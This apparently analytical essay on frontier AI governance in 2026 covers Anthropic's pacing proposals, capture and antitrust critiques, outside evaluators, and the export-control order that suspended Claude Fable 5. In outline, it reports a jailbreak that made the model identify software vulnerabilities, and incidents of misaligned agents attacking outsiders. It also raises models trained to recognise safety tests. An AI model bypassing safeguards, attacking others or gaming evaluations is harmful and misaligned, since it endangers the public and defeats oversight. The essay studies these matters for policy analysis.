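
Most of the recent argument about capture concerns *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published on 12 September 2026. Amodei gave two reasons for improving AI models more slowly. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which worried him because he thought a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents might be able to take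 over the internet within 6 to 12 months. By "pacing" he meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
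2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The second step is legally difficult because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. For the third step, he proposed a deal with China that would ban uses such as designing biological weapons, require tests before release and limit how fast AI may improve itself, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*.

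Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the first step, and Elon Musk, who leads the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

On 30 November, Amodei turned the idea into five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wanted risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve its successor, and safety standards that rise with capability. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the wait would last 60 to 90 days, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release.

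### Trojan horses and moats

Two days after the first essay, Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it seemed "a bit of a Trojan horse". The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* took him to mean that large firms hoped for terms that would favour them over their competitors.

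Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust authorities, objected to the combination of requests. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In business jargon, a moat is whatever protects a company's profits from competitors. Ferguson had said in August that competition between developers was "pretty ferocious" and that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, as Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reported. If he was right, the incumbents did not yet have a moat and so would have a stronger motive to seek one.

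His objection is strongest against the second step. If three laboratories agreed to wait six months before training their next models, each would postpone a huge expense and keep selling its present model without worrying that the others would release a better one. Customers would face a cartel, even if its members had formed it out of fear.

Several antitrust specialists thought the companies needed no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver either, but he was speaking of talks about safety, not an agreement to slow down. As Mondaq points out, the government's 2014 statement permitting companies to share information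 about cyberattacks doesn't necessarily cover coordination on the pace of development or the date of a release. Amodei is probably right that the second step needs the government's help, but Ferguson is also right that a cartel would ask for the same help. According to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had by October approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which didn't reassure anyone.

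Dave Karpf, who teaches political communication at George Washington University, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's concern comes second to commercial ambition, because Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf also thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to require of others, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He concludes that industry can't police itself, and that the outside monitoring Amodei admires in banking works only because the state requires it and can impose heavy fines.

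Karpf's account of Amodei is partly unfair. He attributes a belief in self-regulation to Amodei, but the essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators, and three months earlier Anthropic had proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. In November Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Karpf's point about money still applies to the evaluators already at work.

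Some in China suspected that a slowdown would protect the American lead. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, quotes the Global Times, a state newspaper, which saw the idea as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Amodei is open about wanting to keep that lead. He insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A Chinese researcher could therefore agree with everything he writes about the danger and still reject his terms for a slowdown.

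But the slowdown alone would shrink the American lead. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a law made only American developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next, each wait could reduce that lead by between a sixth and a half. The export controls would protect the lead, but they are also the part of the plan China has most reason to refuse.

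### Sincere and interested at the same time

Alexander replies to the accusation of a corporate plot by citing what Amodei said before he had a company. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a 62-page debate about the risk of superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they would cooperate. That year he also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories linked to an international body. These records are strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger, or the idea of coordination, to sell shares in 2026, but they don't help us judge the details of his present proposals, which he wrote as the head of a company with a great deal to lose.

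Alexander's other reply is that researchers without company ties are worried too, as the AI Impacts survey found. He names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people who made sacrifices to leave AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he quit OpenAI in 2024, although refusing could have cost him 2 million dollars in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Hinton worked for Google until 2023, so he belongs with those who gave up a position. These people are better witnesses than any chief executive, but they testify to the danger, and a sceptic who suspects capture is asking about the remedy. For example, a professor can put the chance of extinction at 10% without endorsing an antitrust waiver.

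Opponents of regulation have financial interests too. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth 3 billion dollars. Aidan Gomez, who called Amodei's plan the latest effort by "Silicon Valley incumbents" to shape the rules, co-founded Cohere, which competes with them. In 2025, Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm with large AI investments, helped launch a political fund with more than 100 million dollars to support candidates who favour light regulation. These interests are a reason to examine the opponents' claims as carefully as Anthropic's, but they don't make Anthropic's claims any truer. The argument also doesn't apply to critics who don't sell AI, such as Ferguson and Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden and argues that existing laws already cover dangerous AI products.

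In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how people can support the same law out of conviction or self-interest. American Baptists campaigned to close liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong, and bootleggers welcomed the law because it removed their competition for a day. A single AI company may have both motives, so showing that it sincerely believes in safety rules doesn't show that it gains nothing from them.

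A company that stands to gain from a rule can still be right that the rule is needed. The chemical company DuPont endorsed international limits on chlorofluorocarbons in 1986, when it had good prospects of selling the substitutes. The gases were still destroying the ozone layer, and the treaty that followed is among the most successful in environmental law.

Reading the proposed clauses is therefore more useful than guessing at motives. A company seeking protection would want federal law to override stricter state laws, and would want compliance to shield it from lawsuits. Amodei rejects both, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have obeyed every regulation. OpenAI looks worse on this test.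 The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the regulatory framework OpenAI published in June 2026 specified the overriding of state law far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which the system would depend. Amodei can reject these protections in an essay without giving anything up, so sceptics will learn more from what Anthropic's lobbyists accept when a bill offers them.

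### What the companies did

A company's conduct is evidence of its sincerity only to the extent that an insincere company would have acted differently. Suppose a sceptic sees a 20% chance that Anthropic puts safety before revenue. She thinks a company that does so has a 60% chance of delaying its next model, and any other company a 30% chance. If Anthropic delays, her estimate should rise to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or 33%. A statement of concern that both kinds of company would make shouldn't change her estimate.

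Sceptics most often cite Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to halt. In February 2026 the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that had never meant the pledge would drop it once keeping it might hurt the business, but a company that meant it and feared reckless competitors might do the same. The episode is therefore weak evidence about sincerity but much stronger evidence about reliability, because a pledge that a company can withdraw just before it would bind protects nobody. Karpf and Amodei can both accept this argument for a mandatory rule.

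In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. These pauses are weak evidence, because they followed incidents in which the companies' agents had attacked outsiders, and any company with competent legal advice would have stopped too. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted in September that none of the companies supporting Amodei's plan had named a model that the plan would delay. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new frontier models that month.

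Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model is better evidence. It postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage, from November to January, although no incident had forced the delay. It will wait longer if its security and alignment work isn't good enough by then. It has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four models in its Gemini 4 series since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

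Some details count the other way. *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic had released new frontier models earlier in November. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days before letting a new model help improve the next, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants in law. This could be because he fears losing ground to competitors that don't wait, or because he prefers gestures that require little sacrifice. Anthropic's shares also rose about 8% in early trading on the day of his announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That isn't good evidence that restraint is profitable, because investors were also reacting to a passage about Anthropic writing more of its own software, which pushed down the shares of Salesforce and Adobe.

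### Who would check the laboratories

If the companies' motives remain uncertain, the practical remedy is to have someone else make the judgement. Whether the examiners are independent depends on who pays and appoints them, who may publish their findings and who can stop a release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, wants a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Amodei prefers a federal regime like the FAA's, alongside evaluators inside each laboratory. Where a proposal doesn't answer one of these questions, the table gives the practice of the organisation it copies.

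| Remedy | Who pays | Who appoints | Who may publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards body | Member firms, as at FINRA | Partly the member firms, as at FINRA | The body, as FINRA does with disciplinary cases | Nobody at first, later the body |
| Federal agency | Taxpayers and levies on the industry, as at the FAA | The president with the Senate's consent, as at the FAA | The agency, while developers must disclose serious incidents | The agency |
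| Evaluators from METR at Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors | Anthropic | METR, apart from narrow redactions | Only Anthropic |

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would at first voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, had asked the Senate for such tests in 2023. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, he welcomed the plan on condition that the body is transparent and independent. A reader of his article saw a difficulty. If the body publishes its tests in advance, developers can train models to recognise them, as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. If it keeps them secret, a start-up that fails can't tell whether it failed fairly.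 A body funded by fees from the largest developers would struggle to rebut an accusation of unfairness. FINRA partly addresses this problem because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and must approve its rules.

A federal agency doesn't depend on the goodwill of the firms it examines, but those firms can still capture it. The FAA let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI agency would also be tempted to rely on company staff, since most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Politics is another source of bias. President Trump, who would have appointed the agency's first head, had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Marcus warned of a conflict of interest because the government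 was considering taking stakes in AI companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video start-up Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for clear procedures whenever an authority blocks a model, but these only help if someone independent enforces them.

Embedded evaluators have gone furthest in practice. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute those redactions without revealing the redacted material, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level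 access in AI safety push*. The biosecurity group SecureBio has much less freedom. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Earlier in the week of the METR announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish.

According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says its evaluators must not own its shares or depend on it financially. Karpf doubts that this is enough. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay will sooner or later apply for one. If someone matches the pay, he expects the money to come from people invested in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the auditor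 that approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The comparison is too harsh in one respect, because Andersen earned large fees from Enron, and Anthropic's rule forbids that kind of dependence. But the problem of future jobs is real, and Anthropic could reduce it by promising not to hire its evaluators for some years.

Security professionals disagreed about Anthropic's announcement. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought it was better than nothing, but said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so he would judge Anthropic by whether it adds evaluators as its models become more capable.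 Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners, who rotate so that they don't grow too close to the bank. By December, thezvi thought that Anthropic, like OpenAI, was giving evaluators less than the full employee-like access it had promised, largely to protect trade secrets.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, would rather not rely on examiners. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he opposed both an antitrust exemption and letting companies write the regulations, and announced a bill to make them liable for damage by agents they had designed recklessly. Juries are harder for companies to capture than examiners are, because jurors hear one case and don't expect a career in the industry. But a court acts only after the damage is done, and the company may not be able to pay for all of it.

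By December 2026, no outside body had the legal power in the United States to make a frontier developer pass a safety test before release. Congress had not created Amodei's agency or required developers to pass Hassabis's tests. President Trump called September's White House accord "morally binding", but Senator Richard Blumenthal objected that a company could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). METR's six evaluators could see more of Anthropic's work than any outsider before them, but they were there because Anthropic had invited them.

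## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

The Commerce Department forced Anthropic's frontier model Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, three days after its launch, even though no US authority could make a developer pass a safety test before release. The department used export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign rivals. Anthropic complied the same evening. Two days later, more than 80 security professionals publicly objected.

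### Eighteen days offline

On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets them find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safeguards against use for cyberattacks or dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that, less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model to the public.

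Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable that week and found a way of prompting it that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. They told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, not just Anthropic's.

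| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time | The Commerce Department's letter reaches Anthropic |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for every customer |
| 14 June | Security professionals publish their open letter |
| 16 June | Bloomberg publishes the Commerce Department's letter |
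| 18 June | Four members of Congress send the department twelve questions |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | The department allows listed organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order didn't formally bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor who advised Presidents Clinton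 and Obama, said in Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* that the real goal had been to block everyone, including Americans.

### What Sacks and Anthropic said

David Sacks, giving the administration's account on 13 June, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had repaired the fault, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Sacks also accused the company of inconsistency. In a post quoted by New Kerala (2026), he argued that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so a bypass that made such a weapon usable had to be serious.

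A source close to Anthropic gave a different account in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying that officials phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would say only that the threat was a matter of national security. The source also said Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and the government had not objected. But an administration official said talks had begun early on Friday and gone on for hours.

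Sacks is probably right that Anthropic refused to withdraw the model. An official told Axios the same, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a similar report from Politico. But "refused to fix" is misleading if the company had only 90 minutes or even a morning. Anthropic announced its repair on 30 June, after working with the government for more than two weeks, so the only way to satisfy officials on 12 June was to take the model down.

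The two sides also disagreed about how serious the finding was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass had exposed a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. It called the bypass narrow, meaning that it unlocked only a few behaviours. No tester had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic added that no developer could make a model completely resistant to bypasses, and that withdrawing every model with a narrow one would halt almost all new releases.

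Later tests supported the argument about marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond existing tools. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, foreign attackers could still do everything described in Amazon's report with other models after Fable was withdrawn.

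The comparison with weaker models doesn't prove that the bypass was harmless. A researcher who tries a bypass on easy problems will find easy flaws that weaker models can also find. This doesn't show whether the same bypass would have worked on harder problems that only Fable could solve. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models, but a sceptical official could reasonably have asked for tests beyond the examples in the report.

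### What outsiders can't check

Neither Amazon's report nor the government's evaluation became public. Amazon said it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments. Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, who heads the firm Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion to the findings. Her judgement is better evidence than that of people who hadn't read the report, but Anthropic chose her to read it, and no independent panel has published an assessment.

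Officials gave several reasons for the order. Sacks wrote about the bypass. Lutnick instead warned in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use or obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but he gave no facts to support this. An official told Axios that no other model reached the level of Mythos, and that any that did would have to go through the administration.

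An earlier dispute better explains why the order covered Mythos 5. The bypass alone can't, because that version already had fewer safeguards and only trusted organisations could use it. Herrera and Nolan, drawing on The Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Press reports named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. A source close to Anthropic said the lab had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

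If diversion was the main concern, the bypass only prompted the order, and Anthropic's tests of other models didn't address the reason for it. Experts couldn't tell which reason they had to refute.

Some suspected that the June order was politically motivated. In February the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated having thrown the company out of his building. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) argued that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by explaining what the threat was, what Anthropic had to do about it and whether other models had the same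 weakness.

The suspicion became harder to sustain on 26 June, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The administration was evidently worried about more than one company. It still treated the two differently, sending OpenAI a request before release and Anthropic an order afterwards.

### The security professionals' open letter

The open letter went to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed by the end of 14 June, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, and others signed later. The signatories accepted that AI affects national security, and not all of them opposed regulation. They mainly objected that the order took a tool away from the people who find and repair software flaws. Mozilla, for example, had used an earlier Mythos model to repair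 hundreds of flaws in its Firefox browser.

The number of signatures is weak evidence about Amazon's finding, because few signatories can have read the report in two days. Some also run companies that use or sell AI tools. Their professional experience is more relevant to the disruption caused by the order, since they know what their teams would do without the model.

The signatories asked for scientific evaluation, democratic rule-making, transparent enforcement with time to fix problems, and minimal restriction. Two days earlier, Anthropic had said publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

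| Condition in the open letter | Closest condition in Anthropic's statement | Did the order meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific evaluation | Grounded in technical facts | Unknown |
| Democratic rule-making | A statutory process | No |
| Transparent enforcement with time to remediate | Transparent, fair and clear | No |
| Minimal restriction | None | No, though the department narrowed the order after two weeks |

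Outsiders haven't seen the work that would show whether the order met the condition of scientific evaluation. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models in another part of the department. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very dangerous model. Nobody has said publicly whether CAISI recommended the order, or whether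 it had tried the bypass on other models by the time of the order.

Democratic rule-making would have let Congress, or at least the public, comment on the rule before it took effect. Congress had given the department broad powers over exports in 2018, so the order had some democratic basis. But the department used a private letter to apply those powers to a new kind of product. Kessler confirmed that the department had not held an interagency review and said it didn't need one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to all. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* added that President Trump's executive order of 2 June had expressly rejected mandatory approval of models before release, yet the department imposed it ten days later with less process than the voluntary scheme.

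The order did worst on transparent enforcement. Anthropic learned of the bypass from Amazon, but says that the government gave it only verbal evidence and that the letter contained no details of the concern. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy. The letter also gave no criteria for lifting the controls. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) records that two Democrats and two Republicans asked for those criteria on 18 June, along with the name of whoever would decide. Because Anthropic didn't know what standard a repaired model had to meet, it had to negotiate one while its product was offline.

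Minimal restriction means using the least drastic measure that deals with the danger. The department could have told Anthropic to block Fable's help with software vulnerabilities while leaving its other uses alone, or let vetted defenders keep Mythos 5. It did the second on 26 June, when it exempted more than 100 American companies and federal agencies from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department had by then evaluated the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. It may have needed two weeks to check those users, but it could have exempted at least the American members of the original Glasswing list on the first day, because Anthropic had built that list in consultation with US security agencies.

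Anthropic's list doesn't mention minimal restriction. Developers and security professionals have different interests here, because a developer mostly wants predictable rules that also apply to its competitors, while security professionals want to keep using the tools. A clear and fair statute could still block much of their work. A developer's own safeguards could also block it, and Anthropic admitted that many users had found Fable's original safeguards too broad. Amodei had gone further than the statement in an essay earlier that month. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he wanted an outside assessment before a government blocked a model, and protection against political favouritism.

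### Whether using a model is an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It has regularly sent such letters to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment about specific customers in China. According to Just Security, the tool is familiar, but using it against every foreign national in the world is unprecedented.

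Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's two legal grounds. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The letter didn't identify any such use, and it also covered the citizens of every other country. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The four members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process they understood this provision to require.

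Even if the department could control the model, it's unclear whether letting someone use it is an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If an Anthropic engineer from France downloads the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, that probably counts as a release. But a customer in Paris who types a question receives only an answer, not the weights. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

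The government could reply that foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own on the answers, so access gives away part of the technology. But the department's rules on foreigners inside the United States don't cover the release of object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined expert can reconstruct some of the original code from it. The government could also argue that an answer containing information needed to build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled technology. That would justify controlling such answers, but Rozenshtein argues that to justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block them.

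Lawyers disagreed about how the order would fare in court. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts had previously treated published code as protected speech. Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face. But he noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered foreign use of American software online. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned against expecting an easy win for Anthropic, because courts give the government considerable leeway on national security. Some commentators had predicted in March that the supply-chain designation would fail in court immediately, but it was still in force in June.

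One customer, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal judge in Washington to annul the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court decided whether the order was lawful. A developer that receives a similar letter will therefore face the same uncertainty, and will probably obey because the penalties apply at once and a judgment could take months.

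### The terms on which access returned

Talks in Washington reached an impasse on 16 June, but the parties kept negotiating. The department cited "significant progress" in a letter of 26 June and withdrew the controls altogether in a letter of 30 June. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing its models, and to tell the government about malicious activity.

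Anthropic announced that it will give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also quickly report significant bypasses, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary security standard for the industry. The company has trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The order therefore still inconveniences programmers, even though Anthropic maintains that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work.

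Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of a bypass. An assessor would score how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily someone could discover the technique. Such a scale would have focused the argument in June. Anthropic's tests suggest a low score on the first measure, but they provide less evidence about the second, and an official might have demanded more. A scale won't prevent another dispute unless both sides also agree on who assigns the scores and what score justifies withdrawing a model.

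The government gave up little in return. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The specific terms of those commitments remain undisclosed. The department's letter doesn't define a breach or promise notice, a hearing or an appeal. Spencer Fane represented Legion in its suit, so it isn't neutral, but it quotes the department's reservation directly.

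The order also affected other developers. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the voluntary process. A developer that hears this will probably submit its next model for review, whether or not it believes the order was justified. One person told Axios that the result was effectively a licensing regime.

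In September, Lutnick said that the administration now trusted Anthropic, telling Axios, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (*Lutnick*, 2026). These words were unhelpful for an expert who had suspected that the order was about obedience, because Lutnick could have mentioned the improved safeguards instead.

### The best defence of the order

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out a reading in which the system worked as designed. On this reading, if officials conclude that a bypass could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious move is to stop the export first and examine the technical merits later, because the government can reverse an unnecessary suspension but not a successful attack.

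Speed matters particularly for a bypass because once one team has found a technique, others may find it too, and Fable was already available to hundreds of millions of people. In the earlier comparison between acting and waiting, this means a high *q*, the chance that harm arrives before better evidence does. That Friday, officials had a warning from a company that knew the model well and was a major investor in its developer. At least five other companies had also called them, according to Axios. Officials also had Anthropic's own statements that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. If they had ignored all this and a hospital network had then gone down, they would have had no excuse.

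Secrecy can also be justified. A public description of the bypass might have helped attackers reproduce it, and evidence about a foreign intelligence service might have revealed how American agencies got it. A public consultation lasting weeks would have been too slow, because people could use the technique that night.

These arguments justify a quick suspension of a few days better than one of 18 days. By the following week, Anthropic's engineers were in Washington, and officials could have compared Fable with other models. Secrecy was a reason to withhold the technique from the public, but not from Anthropic, which already had Amazon's report. Officials could also have said what would end the suspension without revealing the technique. The arguments also depend on the delay having done little harm. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, feared that foreign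 customers would switch from American companies to Chinese ones. Defenders lost time too, although nobody has published an estimate of the harm that did.

The defence of the order is stronger if the government was mainly worried that a foreign agency might get Mythos 5 itself through a trusted partner. Tests showing that weaker models can find the same flaws don't address that concern. But a narrower order on Mythos 5 access would have addressed it without shutting down Fable.

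### What a better order would have contained

The four members of Congress asked twelve questions, which covered most of what was missing. They asked for the legal basis and the technical evaluations. They also asked who had prepared the evaluations, whether other models had the same capability, when officials first raised their concern, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the fault, and how the restriction would end.

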